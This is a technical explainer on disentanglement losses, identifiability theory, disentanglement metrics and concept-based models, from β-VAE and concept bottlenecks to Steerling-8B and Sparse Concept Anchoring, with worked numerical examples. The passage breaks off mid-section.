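Suppose a variable distinguishes red images from blue ones, with μ = 1 for red, μ = −1 for blue and σ = 0.5 for both. The divergence is then 0.82 for every image. It falls to zero only if μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, but then the variable carries no information about the image. Training therefore keeps a variable only if it reduces the reconstruction loss by more than its divergence adds to the total loss.

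β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, multiplies the second term by a number β greater than 1. With β = 4, the colour variable costs 3.27. If it lowers the reconstruction error by 2, it is worth having in an ordinary VAE, but in this β-VAE the loss would be lower without it.

### Penalising only dependence

Averaged over the dataset, the divergence is the sum of three quantities:

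I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ q(zⱼ)) + Σ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ N(0, 1))

Here q(z) is the distribution of latent vectors over the whole dataset. The first quantity is the mutual information, or how much information a latent vector carries about its input. The second, the total correlation, is zero only if the latent variables are independent. The third measures how far the distribution of each variable, taken alone, is from a standard Gaussian.

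Suppose two latent variables have σ = 0.5 for every image, and their means are jointly Gaussian across the dataset, with variance 0.75 and covariance 0.6. Each variable then has a total variance of 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, and their correlation is 0.6. The average divergence is 1.386, of which mutual information contributes 1.163, total correlation 0.223 and the last term 0. Raising β from 1 to 4 adds 3.49 to the loss through mutual information and only 0.67 through total correlation, so most of the added penalty pushes the model to discard information.

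FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, both from 2018, keep the ordinary VAE loss and add an extra penalty on total correlation alone:

γ · KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ q(zⱼ))

Computing the total correlation exactly would require the whole training set at every step. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) describes how FactorVAE and β-TCVAE estimate it. FactorVAE trains a second network to distinguish real latent vectors from shuffled ones, in which each coordinate comes from a different image. If the real vectors are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), shuffling also produces (1, −1), which is easy to recognise as fake. If even a perfect classifier could do no better than chance, the variables are independent. β-TCVAE estimates the total correlation from a small batch of images with a formula, which is biased but doesn't need a second network.

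### Asking each latent variable to change few pixels

A loss can also act on what the decoder does with each latent variable. Rhodes and Lee proposed such a loss in 2021 in *Local Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders Using Jacobian L1 Regularization*:

L = −log p(x|z) + γ Σ |∂gᵢ/∂zⱼ| + β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ N(0, I))

The derivative ∂gᵢ/∂zⱼ is the rate at which pixel i of the decoder's output changes with latent variable j. The table of all these derivatives is the decoder's Jacobian.

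Suppose an image has two pixels, and each latent variable controls one of them. The Jacobian has entries 1, 0, 0 and 1, whose absolute values add up to 2. After a 45-degree rotation of the latent space, all four entries have absolute value 0.71, and the sum rises to 2.83. The penalty is therefore lower for the original axes.

Training an ordinary VAE already favors some orientations of the latent axes over others, because the VAE adds independent noise to each latent variable. Reconstruction is best when the directions that change the image most get the least noise, which is possible only if those directions lie along the axes. But if two directions change the image equally, they need the same amount of noise, and rotating the axes within the plane of those directions makes no difference to reconstruction. The new penalty can favor some of these rotations over others.

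Rhodes and Lee tested this penalty on images of three identical black dots in random positions. With the penalty, separate latent variables moved separate dots, whereas a β-VAE mixed the dots' movements. The penalty also helped to separate four robot arms in tiled photographs. On the dots, the network trained with the penalty had higher disentanglement scores than six other methods, but only when the scores were computed within small regions of the data. Over the whole dataset, its scores were no better than a β-VAE's. A variable could move one dot in some images and a different dot in others, so a person couldn't give it a single label. Training with the penalty took about 2.5 hours, compared with 45 minutes for a β-VAE.

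The penalty can also favour the wrong variables. Suppose z₁ brightens both pixels, while z₂ brightens one and darkens the other. The absolute values of the Jacobian's entries then add up to 4. Rotating the latent space by 45 degrees gives one variable per pixel and lowers the sum to 2.83, so the penalty would replace brightness and contrast with variables that are less meaningful for this image. Rhodes and Lee don't expect their method to help with changes to a whole image, such as lighting.

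### Why independence doesn't identify the factors

Locatello and colleagues proved that independence alone can't determine which latent variables generated the data. Suppose the data come from a decoder g and two or more independent latent variables z with a probability density. There are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, even though almost everywhere each coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z. Using u = f(z) as the latent variables and g(f⁻¹(u)) as the decoder gives the same data with the same probabilities, so the data alone can't determine whether z or u produced them.

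The simplest case is a rotation of two independent standard Gaussians:

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

The new variables each have a variance of ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so the total correlation is zero before and after the rotation. As described earlier, a rotation can also leave an autoencoder's task loss unchanged. But if z₁ is size and z₂ is colour, each new variable mixes size and colour.

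A plain rotation doesn't work for every distribution. If z₁ and z₂ are uniform, their possible values form a square, which a 45-degree rotation turns into a diamond. At the diamond's corners, knowing one coordinate determines the other, so the new variables are dependent. The proof gets around this by turning the variables into Gaussians first:

1. Replace each variable with its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1.
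2. Replace each percentile with the value at that percentile of a standard Gaussian.
3. Rotate the result so that every new coordinate mixes all the old ones.
4. Undo step 2, then step 1.

For two uniform variables, this procedure maps (0.5, 0.84) to (0, 0.99), then to (−0.70, 0.70), and finally to (0.24, 0.76). Steps 1, 2 and 4 preserve independence because they transform each coordinate separately. The rotation in step 3 preserves it because the variables are standard Gaussians at that point.

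The theorem doesn't rule out a method succeeding on a particular dataset, since real data may have structure that helps, as Locatello and colleagues point out. To succeed, the method must favour some solutions over others for reasons other than independence, and that preference must suit the data.

### Scoring disentanglement

Researchers test these methods on images whose factors they know. One common score is the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor, they find the two latent variables that have the highest mutual information with it, subtract the smaller value from the larger and divide by the factor's entropy. They then average the results over the factors.

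Another score, DCI disentanglement, is computed by training a model to predict each factor from the latent variables and checking whether each variable helps predict only one factor. For example, the factors might be colour (red or blue) and size (small or large), each carrying one bit of information.

| What the latent variables encode | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ colour, z₂ size | 1 | 1 |
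| z₁ colour, z₂ size, z₃ colour again | 0.5 | 1 |
| z₁ all four combinations of colour and size, z₂ nothing | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, z₁ and z₃ contain the same amount of information about colour, so the gap for colour is 0 and the average is 0.5. DCI disentanglement doesn't penalise the copy, because each variable still encodes only one factor. In the last row, z₁ alone contains all the information about both factors, so MIG is perfect even though z₁ mixes them.

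Scores can also disagree because researchers estimate the relationship between factors and latent variables differently. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) found systematic differences from both sources. Their version of MIG sorts each latent variable's values into 20 bins, while their version of DCI uses decision trees. The two scores usually ranked trained models similarly, but agreement among all the scores varied by dataset.

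In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested such scores on artificial representations and found that each failed in at least one common situation. For example, the mean correlation coefficient pairs each factor with one latent variable and averages the absolute values of their correlations. Suppose two factors a and b have variance 1, and the latent variables are 2a + b and a + 2b. The score is 0.89 if the factors are independent and 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9, although the encoder mixes the factors in the same way in both cases.

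With too few samples, some latent variable will match each factor by chance. In one test by Joshi and colleagues, with half as many latent variables as samples, pure noise scored 0.83 out of 1 on this metric. They recommend reporting the score of a random representation alongside the real one.

### Twelve thousand trained models

Locatello and colleagues (2018) compared six methods, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, on seven datasets of small images. All the models had the same architecture, with ten latent variables. The researchers trained each method on each dataset at six regularisation strengths, with 50 random seeds per strength, producing more than 12,000 models.

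The choice of loss explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. The loss and its strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A run with a poor setting and a good seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and a bad seed. No method was consistently best.

This would matter less if researchers could recognise the good runs. But the scores require known factors, and anyone who already had enough labels could use them in training. Locatello and colleagues looked for substitutes that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error and the total correlation, and found no reliable one. They also tried choosing a method and strength on one dataset and using them on another. They compared the resulting model with a randomly chosen one:

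| How they chose the setting | Chosen setting did at least as well |
|---|---|
| Same dataset, same score, different seed | 80.7% |
| Same dataset, different score | 62.6% |
| Different dataset, same score | 59.3% |
| Different dataset, different score | 54.9% |

Someone with a new, unlabelled dataset faces a situation like the one in the last two rows, where the choice was little better than random.

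The losses reduced the total correlation of the values that the encoder draws at random. But researchers normally use the means as the representation, and for most methods the means became more dependent as the penalty grew stronger. The encoder's noise can hide this dependence. Suppose two means each have a variance of 0.1, their correlation is 0.9, and the encoder adds independent noise with a variance of 0.9 to each. The correlation between the sampled values is then only 0.09. DIP-VAE-I, one of the six methods, avoided the problem; it penalises the covariance of the means directly.

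Models with higher disentanglement scores didn't reliably need fewer labelled examples to learn to predict the factors. Locatello and colleagues treat this result with caution, because few of their models were well disentangled. They didn't test whether people found the latent variables easier to understand.

The 2020 version of the study, with more than 14,000 models and an eighth dataset of real robot photographs, reached the same conclusions. All these networks were small, but results still vary widely between runs in newer experiments of this kind. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) trained a β-VAE on images of three-dimensional shapes with ten random seeds and got an average DCI score of 0.53, with a spread of ±0.30.

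### Extra information that restores a unique answer

The theorem applies to methods that use only unlabelled images and no other information about how the factors behave. Additional information can rule out the entangled solutions.

**An auxiliary variable.** Suppose each image comes with an auxiliary variable, a label that identifies which of two collections the image belongs to. Size has variance 1 in both collections, while colour has variance 1 in the first and 4 in the second. The 45-degree rotation gives variables with covariance ½(1 − 4) = −1.5 in the second collection, so they are not independent there. Requiring independence within each collection leaves only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees, which reorder the variables or reverse their signs. If size and colour both had variance 4 in the second collection, every rotation would still work, so the auxiliary variable must change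 the factors' distributions in different ways.

In 2020, Khemakhem and colleagues proved a result of this kind for nonlinear decoders and called their model the identifiable VAE, or iVAE. The latent variables must be independent given an auxiliary variable, such as a class label or a position in time, and their distributions must vary enough with that variable.

**Paired examples.** Two photographs might show objects of the same size in different colours. In the original coordinates only one variable differs between them, but after the rotation both do. A loss that requires the latent vectors of a pair to differ in as few coordinates as possible therefore rules out the rotation. To separate two factors, the data must include pairs in which one changes and the other doesn't.

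In *Discovering Interpretable Representations for Both Deep Generative and Discriminative Models*, Adel, Ghahramani and Weller (2018) used labels for a small subset of the data. Like Esser and colleagues, they trained an invertible map from an existing latent space to a new one, but in their method the labelled properties have a simple linear relationship to the new latent variables. On handwritten digits, one new variable changed which digit appeared and another changed its thickness. Because people choose the properties, the method doesn't rely on statistical independence to find them.

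**Sparsity.** We might assume that each factor affects only a few of the observed variables, or only a few other factors over time. In the first two-pixel example, the right latent variables had two nonzero derivatives and the rotated ones had four, so the sparsest solution is the right one. This works only if the true factors have sufficiently different sparse effects. In the brightness example they don't, and the sparsest solution is wrong.

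*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) proves that groups of latent variables can be identified under several assumptions about how factors act on the data, including sparsity. This holds even when the factors are statistically dependent, but it does not necessarily extend to each variable within a group. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) also aims for partial guarantees, such as separating the latent factors that two sets of observed variables share from those that affect only one set.

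### Orthogonal effects

Simon and colleagues replace independence with two other conditions. First, the columns of the decoder's Jacobian must be orthogonal everywhere, so that small changes to two different factors change the image in perpendicular directions. Second, every combination of factor values must be possible, even if some are rare.

They illustrate the second condition with a ball on a rectangular field. We can describe its position by x and y, or by its distance and angle from the centre. In either description, small changes to the two coordinates move the ball in perpendicular directions, so both descriptions satisfy the first condition. Only x and y satisfy the second, because every x can occur with every y, whereas the largest distances occur only at the angles of the corners. On a round field, x and y would fail the second condition, because a ball at the far left can only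 be halfway up.

Simon and colleagues proved that, under some further technical assumptions, these conditions determine the factors except for their order and a stretching of each one's scale. They then trained 720 networks on artificial data that satisfied the conditions. Networks with and without a penalty for non-orthogonal columns fitted the data equally well, but only those with the penalty recovered the factors, often almost perfectly.

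Simon and colleagues say that their results challenge the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. But their proof is compatible with Locatello and colleagues' theorem, which shows only that some further assumption is needed. We don't yet know whether the new assumptions hold for ordinary photographs, and experiments on artificial data can't settle this.

Orthogonality helps explain why VAEs sometimes work. Since a VAE's independent noise encourages orthogonal columns, Simon and colleagues replaced it with noise that can be correlated across variables. They kept the architecture, the training procedure and the pressure towards independence the same.

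| Method | DCI, flat shapes | DCI, 3D shapes | MIG, flat shapes | MIG, 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| FactorVAE | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| β-VAE with flexible noise | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The flexible version's scores were less than 60% of the ordinary β-VAE's in every column, even though it can match the standard Gaussian more closely. If independence were enough, it should have done at least as well. The result is good evidence that much of the disentanglement in VAEs comes from a detail of the encoder that researchers had often treated as a convenience. It also fits the large study's finding that the choice of loss mattered little, since all six methods in that study used the same kind of noise.

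### Which factors count as the right ones

All these guarantees assume that the data have one correct set of factors. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit in which temperature, resistance, current and voltage can be measured. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current together determine voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely. A latent space that encodes only temperature and current therefore contains the same information as one that encodes all four. Which is more useful depends on what people want to do with it, and a loss computed from unlabelled data doesn't include that information.

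## Losses that tie latent units to labelled concepts

People can supply that information by labelling examples with the concepts they care about, such as "bone spur" for an x-ray. A loss can then tie each concept to its own latent unit. This removes the freedom to rotate those units, because a rotated unit would no longer match its label. But a unit that matches its label can also encode other things, and the network may not rely on that unit.

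### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, g, predicts labelled concepts from the input, and the second, f, predicts the output from those concepts alone:

x → ĉ = g(x) → ŷ = f(ĉ)

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for modern networks and compared three ways to train the two parts:

- **Independent training** fits g to the concept labels and f to the true concepts. The second part sees predicted concepts only after training.
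- **Sequential training** fits g first, then fits f to g's predictions.
- **Joint training** fits both parts at once.

The joint loss is

L = L_task(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_concept(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

As λ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary training without concepts. When λ is very large, it resembles sequential training.

Suppose a model grades knee arthritis from 0 to 3 using two concepts, with ŷ = 2 × narrowing + 1 × spur. One x-ray shows a narrowed joint and no bone spur, so the true concepts are (1, 0) and the true grade is 2. The model predicts concepts of (0.9, 0.8) and a grade of 2.6. With squared errors, the task loss is 0.36 and the concept loss is 0.01 + 0.64 = 0.65. The total loss, which is the task loss plus λ times the concept loss, is 1.01 if λ = 1 but only 0.37 if λ = 0.01. With the smaller λ, the concept loss therefore does little to correct the spur score during training.

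Koh and colleagues used about 36,000 knee x-rays labelled with ten clinical concepts, and about 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species labelled with 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The x-ray errors in the table are root mean square errors in the predicted grade.

| Training | X-ray error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
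| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not worsen predictions on the x-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by a few percentage points. Training with concept labels also predicted concepts more accurately than probing an ordinary network afterwards. The bottleneck models got about 3% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 9% for linear probes.

### Correcting one concept

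In the knee example, a radiologist might notice that the supposed spur is an image artefact. If she then sets its score to 0, the grade drops from 2.6 to 1.8 without retraining.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with their recorded values. Correcting two concepts reduced the x-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The simulation involved no radiologist and assumed that every correction was right. The bird results are even more optimistic because every bird of a species had the same attribute labels.

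Independent training gave the best results once all ten x-ray concepts were correct, because the second part of the model, f, had learned from true concepts. Before any corrections, it did slightly worse than the other two methods. Corrections slightly worsened the x-ray model trained jointly with λ = 0.01. Its concept scores matched the true concepts less well, so f had learned to use scores that meant something other than the labelled concepts.

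### Concept whitening

A bottleneck forces the whole prediction through the labelled concepts. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, instead align a few axes of a layer with concepts and leave the other axes unlabelled. Their module replaces batch normalisation, a standard operation that rescales each coordinate, and works in two steps.

1. **Whitening.** Subtract the average latent vector μ and multiply by a matrix W, giving ψ(z) = W(z − μ). W satisfies WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix. Every coordinate then has variance 1 and no correlation with the others.
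2. **Rotation.** Multiply by Qᵀ, where the columns q₁, q₂, … of Q are perpendicular and have length 1. These columns become the new axes.

Rotating whitened vectors leaves them uncorrelated, so the first step can't choose the axes. The second step chooses them with labelled example images, by maximising

Σⱼ average of qⱼ · ψ(z) over the images of concept j

Suppose that, after whitening, the average latent vector is (0.6, 0.8) for pictures of aeroplanes and (−0.8, 0.6) for pictures of beds. With the original axes, the objective is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. Choosing q₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and q₂ = (−0.8, 0.6) raises the objective to 2 and moves the averages to (1, 0) and (0, 1).

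Training alternates between the two goals. The network learns its normal task with Q fixed, and after every 20 batches the program updates Q using the concept images. The concept images can come from a separate dataset, so the main dataset needs no concept labels. Chen and colleagues put the module into four pretrained networks that recognise types of scene. After one more pass through the data, accuracy changed by between −0.6 and +0.2 percentage points.

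In one of these networks, the average cosine similarity between images of different concepts was 0.05 with whitening and about 0.74 without it. It was also about 0.74 with an extra loss that only trained units to classify the concepts. Some of this difference arises because whitening subtracts the average. For example, (11, 10) and (10, 11) have a cosine similarity of 0.995, but they point in opposite directions once we subtract their average. Results on held-out images are better evidence, since the new axes generally sorted these images by concept more accurately than directions found after training did.

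An axis can still fail to capture the concept it is labelled with. When Chen and colleagues applied the module to the second layer, the images furthest along the "airplane" axis showed white or grey objects on blue backgrounds. These images all showed aeroplanes only when the module was applied to a late layer. Whitening also forces the axes to be uncorrelated, even for concepts that occur together, such as "airplane" and "sky". Chen and colleagues suggest giving related concepts a shared group of axes that can correlate with each other.

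### How concept scores leak information

A concept bottleneck can pass on more information than the concept labels contain. The concept "spur" has two values, but a network's score for it can be any number between 0 and 1, and the second part of the network can use the exact number. Researchers call this extra information "leakage". According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), Margeloiu et al. and Mahinpei et al. showed in 2021 that concept representations can contain information beyond their intended meaning.

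A demonstration requires a task where knowing the true concept doesn't help predict the label. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an artificial dataset for such a task. In a simpler version that can be checked by hand, the input x is a single number, the concept is whether x is positive, and the label is 1 if x is more than 1 away from zero. The concept predictor is the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻²ˣ).

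| x | True concept | Label | Concept score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

Half the inputs with each concept value have the label 1, so knowing the true concept doesn't help predict the label. But a label predictor that answers 1 when the concept predictor's score is below 0.1 or above 0.9 is always right. The concept predictor was trained without the labels, and its scores give the correct concept every time when rounded. Leakage can therefore occur without joint training, though joint training can make it worse by rewarding it.

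Correcting a concept score can now make the prediction wrong. For x = 0.5, a person who knows that the concept is present might change its score from 0.73 to 1. This correction is accurate, but it changes the predicted label from 0 to 1, which is the wrong label.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that the scores ĉ add about the label y once we know the concepts c:

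I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the example, H is 1 bit when we know only the concept and 0 when we also know the score, so the leakage is 1 bit. Scores can also leak information about other concepts, such as when a "spur" score reveals whether the joint is narrow.

A model can have a low leakage score without relying on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, with one training run each. An ordinary concept bottleneck model had a concept-to-label leakage of 0.052, and the highest value was 0.108. A design called ECBM scored 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

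The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before passing it on. This limits each score to a yes or no, but it treats 0.51 and 0.99 as equally certain. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds a component that predicts each latent unit from its concept. In the example, the best single guess for a positive x is 0.84, halfway between 0.73 and 0.95, so each squared error is 0.012. Training can lower this error by moving the two scores together, which removes the leaked information.

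### Side channels and a penalty for using them

Leakage often improves accuracy because the chosen concepts leave out something the task needs. Many newer models carry this missing information in a side channel z, a set of unlabelled numbers computed from the input and passed to the final predictor. Koh and colleagues had already pointed out in 2020 that if the side channel also encodes bone spurs, correcting the "spur" score leaves the side channel's information about spurs uncorrected.

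In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) measure how much a model relies on this route. They run the model twice, once normally and once with z replaced by a value that doesn't depend on the input. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the predicted class stays the same. A model that never needs its side channel scores 100%. With 1,000 test inputs, the statistical bound they use gives a margin of error of about 4.3 percentage points.

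Their penalty discourages differences between the two runs. Written as a loss to minimise, the objective for one example is

L = −log p(y | c, x) − α log p(c | x) + β · D(p, p̄)

The first two terms reward correct outputs and correct concepts. D measures the difference between p, the output probabilities with the side channel, and p̄, those without it. Suppose a model gives a face a 0.9 probability of being "young" with the side channel and 0.6 without it. The predicted class doesn't change, so this face counts as a success in the independence score. But the total variation distance, one possible choice for D, is 0.3, so the penalty still pushes the two probabilities closer together.

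Debot and Marra tested the penalty on a task using celebrity photographs, where the labelled attributes aren't sufficient, and on adding two handwritten digits, where the concepts (which digits appear) are. They rounded the concept scores to prevent leakage. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels in both tasks.

With the penalty, the trade-off between accuracy and independence from the side channel depended on the final predictor. On the digits, models with a neural network as the final predictor reached high accuracy with almost no use of the side channel, while those with a linear predictor were accurate only if they relied on it. A linear predictor takes a weighted sum of the concepts, which can't compute every function of them. For example, it can't detect that exactly one of two concepts is present unless the side channel supplies "the first without the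 second" and "the second without the first". So using a simple, readable predictor can make a model depend more on side-channel values that people can't interpret.

On the celebrity photographs, the most accurate linear model trained with the penalty reached 84.75% accuracy, compared with 84.94% without it. Its largest weights for "young" belonged to concepts such as grey hair, whereas many of the largest weights in the model trained without the penalty belonged to the side channel. The penalty also made corrections to concepts more effective. A stronger penalty increased independence but reduced accuracy more. The experiments used small networks on image tasks, and Debot and Marra list language as future work.

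### Guide Labs' language model

The company Guide Labs has built a language model, Steerling-8B, around the same ideas. It has 8 billion parameters and generates text by filling in masked tokens, one block at a time. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, describe its concept module, which sits between the transformer and the final step that scores each possible token:

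1. Two small components read the hidden state h and give each concept a score between 0 and 1. One scores the labelled concepts, and the other scores a typically much larger set of unlabelled ones.
2. Every concept has a learned vector. The module multiplies each vector by its concept's score and adds them up, giving k̂ for the labelled concepts and û for the unlabelled ones.
3. The final step receives k̂ + û in place of h.

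The training loss has four terms:

L = L_token + λ₁L_concept + λ₂L_indep + λ₃L_rec

L_token is the ordinary loss for predicting tokens. L_concept is for labels that record only whether a concept occurs somewhere in a passage. If the concept's scores on three tokens are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, the probability that it occurs at least once is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, and the loss compares this probability with the label. L_indep is the sum of the squared covariances between the coordinates of k̂ and those of û, so it discourages the unlabelled part from duplicating the labelled part. L_rec trains û to match what remains of h after subtracting the vectors of the concepts that are actually present.

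Because the last step is linear, each concept's contribution to a token's score can be computed exactly. If a concept has a score of 0.8 and the dot product of its vector with the token's weights is 2.5, the concept adds 2 to the token's score. Setting the concept's score to zero lowers the token's score by exactly 2.

The sum is exact whatever the concepts mean, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. A unit labelled "sports" might also encode gender, and the calculation would still give the unit's correct effect, but under an incomplete name. The unlabelled part also works as a side channel. L_indep doesn't prevent the model from relying on it, because a side channel can be unrelated to the concepts and still determine the output, as Debot and Marra point out.

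Nobody could label enough text by hand, so Guide Labs trained an automatic annotator, which labelled more than a trillion tokens with over 33,000 concepts. Madsen and colleagues trained the model on 1.35 trillion tokens and report that its average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison can't separate the effect of the concept module from the effect of less training. Their series of smaller models with and without the module is a better comparison. Over a thousandfold range of computing power, the module reduced performance by a small amount that didn't change with scale. They also report that larger models predicted concepts more accurately and relied more on them.

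Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes finding the concepts behind a harmful output, such as instructions for making explosives, and suppressing them while the model runs. All these performance figures and demonstrations come from Guide Labs itself.

### Outside tests of Steerling-8B

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether changing concepts could correct the model's mistakes. They gave it descriptions of patients and checked whether it recognised those who needed urgent help. Of 132 urgent cases written by a doctor, it recognised 47 and missed 85. For each case, they then changed the 20 concepts most associated with that type of emergency and, as a control, random concepts.

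| Intervention | Missed cases corrected | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress relevant concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Suppress random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

The two interventions did not differ significantly (p = 0.84). Suppressing the relevant concepts worked best of the five settings tested, although one would expect strengthening them to help the model detect an emergency. These results suggest that the changes disturbed the model's output without correcting its reasoning.

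Basu and colleagues found that 99.92% of concept scores were below 0.01 and concluded that the concepts contribute very little to the representation. Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with the company's claim that the model relies on its concepts. Sparse scores don't prove that the concepts contribute little, because 0.08% of 33,732 concepts is about 27 per token, and a few strong concepts can matter a great deal. Replacing the unlabelled part with a constant, as Debot and Marra do, would directly measure how much the model relies on its concepts.

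The test has other limits. It covered only one task and used a keyword search to score the answers. Steerling-8B was also poor at the task to begin with, flagging 30% of non-urgent cases as urgent and recognising only 35% of urgent ones. Three months later, Plant and Guo (2026), in *Introducing Clarity*, announced a version trained to follow instructions, which might respond differently.

In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), another outside group used the model's concept contributions to study why certain examples in a prompt made its answers sound more overconfident. The largest changes were in general concepts about procedures and reasoning, not in medical ones. This use of the tool is plausible, but the group took the contributions as given and didn't check whether the concepts' names were accurate.

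## Anchoring a few concepts at chosen places in the latent space

A concept bottleneck needs a label for every concept its task depends on. A more modest approach is to reserve a known place in the latent space for each of a few important concepts and let training arrange the rest. People would then know where to look if they wanted to monitor, suppress or delete one of these concepts. In a language model, the chosen concepts might be deception or knowledge about dangerous viruses. Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments with colours, digits and small language models.

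### Ordering one dimension by a musical attribute

Pati and Lerch (2019), in *Latent Space Regularization for Explicit Control of Musical Attributes*, trained variational autoencoders on single bars of folk melodies. They wanted the first latent number to rise with a melody's rhythmic complexity and the third to rise with its pitch range. Their extra loss is the average, over all pairs of melodies in a batch, of

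(tanh(zᵢ − zⱼ) − sgn(aᵢ − aⱼ))²

Here z is the chosen latent number and a is the attribute. The function sgn gives 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones, and tanh maps any number to one between −1 and 1.

Suppose melody i is more complex than melody j. The pair adds 0.38 to the loss if zᵢ is larger than zⱼ by 0.4, and only 0.001 if it is larger by 2. If zᵢ is smaller by 0.4, the pair adds 1.90. The loss is small when the values are in the right order and clearly separated, but it doesn't require a melody twice as complex to have twice the value.

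Pati and Lerch scored the result with linear regression. The network trained to order both attributes averaged 0.90, and one trained without the extra loss scored very close to zero. All their networks reconstructed new melodies with about 99% accuracy, so ordering the attributes did little harm to reconstruction. But the method needs a value of the attribute for every melody. A program can calculate pitch range from the notes, but there is no known formula for a concept like deception.

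### The terms of Sparse Concept Anchoring

Fraser and Wielopolski designed Sparse Concept Anchoring for concepts with few and unreliable labels. They argue for shaping the latent space during training because networks become harder to reorganise after the early stages. Their loss is

L = L_task + λ_sep · Ω_sep + Σ λ_c · Ω_c

with one or more terms Ω_c for each anchored concept c.

Before computing these terms, the network divides each latent vector by its length. The result, ẑ, has length 1, so the normalized vectors all lie on a sphere and differ only in direction.

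The separation term Ω_sep is the average of (ẑᵢ · ẑⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over all pairs in a batch. This power is 0.37 for two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.99, but less than 0.0001 at a similarity of 0.9. The term therefore pushes near-duplicates apart and has little effect on most other pairs.

For an example labelled with concept c, the anchor loss is 1 − ẑ · v, where ẑ is the latent vector scaled to length 1 and v is the direction reserved for c. In the colour encoder from the first section, red had the latent vector (4, 3), which scales to (0.8, 0.6). If the anchor for red is (1, 0), the loss is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Turning the vector to (0.96, 0.28) would lower it to 0.04. Orange, at (0.6, 0.8), would have a loss of 0.4, but only if someone labelled it red.

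**Subspace.** Some concepts need more than one direction, as the circle of hues does. For these, the loss is the sum of the squared coordinates outside a reserved set. If the first two of four dimensions are reserved for vivid colours, a vivid colour at (0.6, 0.64, 0.48, 0) has a loss of 0.48² + 0² ≈ 0.23. A vivid colour anywhere in the reserved plane has zero loss.

**Repulsion.** Each of these terms has a reversed version that pushes examples away from a direction or a set of dimensions. The reversed versions apply to every example, so they need no labels.

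The labels in the experiments were noisy on purpose. Each time the network saw a colour, it received the label "red" with probability

0.08 · [r(1 − g/2 − b/2)]⁸

Pure red has an 8% chance of getting the label each time it appears, and orange, (1, 0.5, 0), has a 0.8% chance. On average, 83 of the 96,064 examples in a training run carried the label, or about 0.09%. But the colours came from a grid of only 512, so the network saw each one about 188 times, and pure red would get about 15 labels per run. The same percentage could provide much weaker guidance in a text corpus where most passages appear once.

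The weights λ also had to change during training. Fraser and Wielopolski found no fixed values that worked well in any of their experiments, so they adjusted the schedules by hand while watching the latent space develop.

### Suppressing and deleting red

Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 colour autoencoders per experiment, each with a different random seed and four or five latent numbers. They anchored red to the first axis and then tried two ways of removing it.

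While the network runs, suppression subtracts the part of a latent vector that points towards the red anchor, without changing the weights. A red encoded exactly at the anchor becomes the zero vector, which gives the decoder no information about the colour. If the decoder then outputs middle grey, the mean squared error for red is (0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5²)/3 = 0.25.

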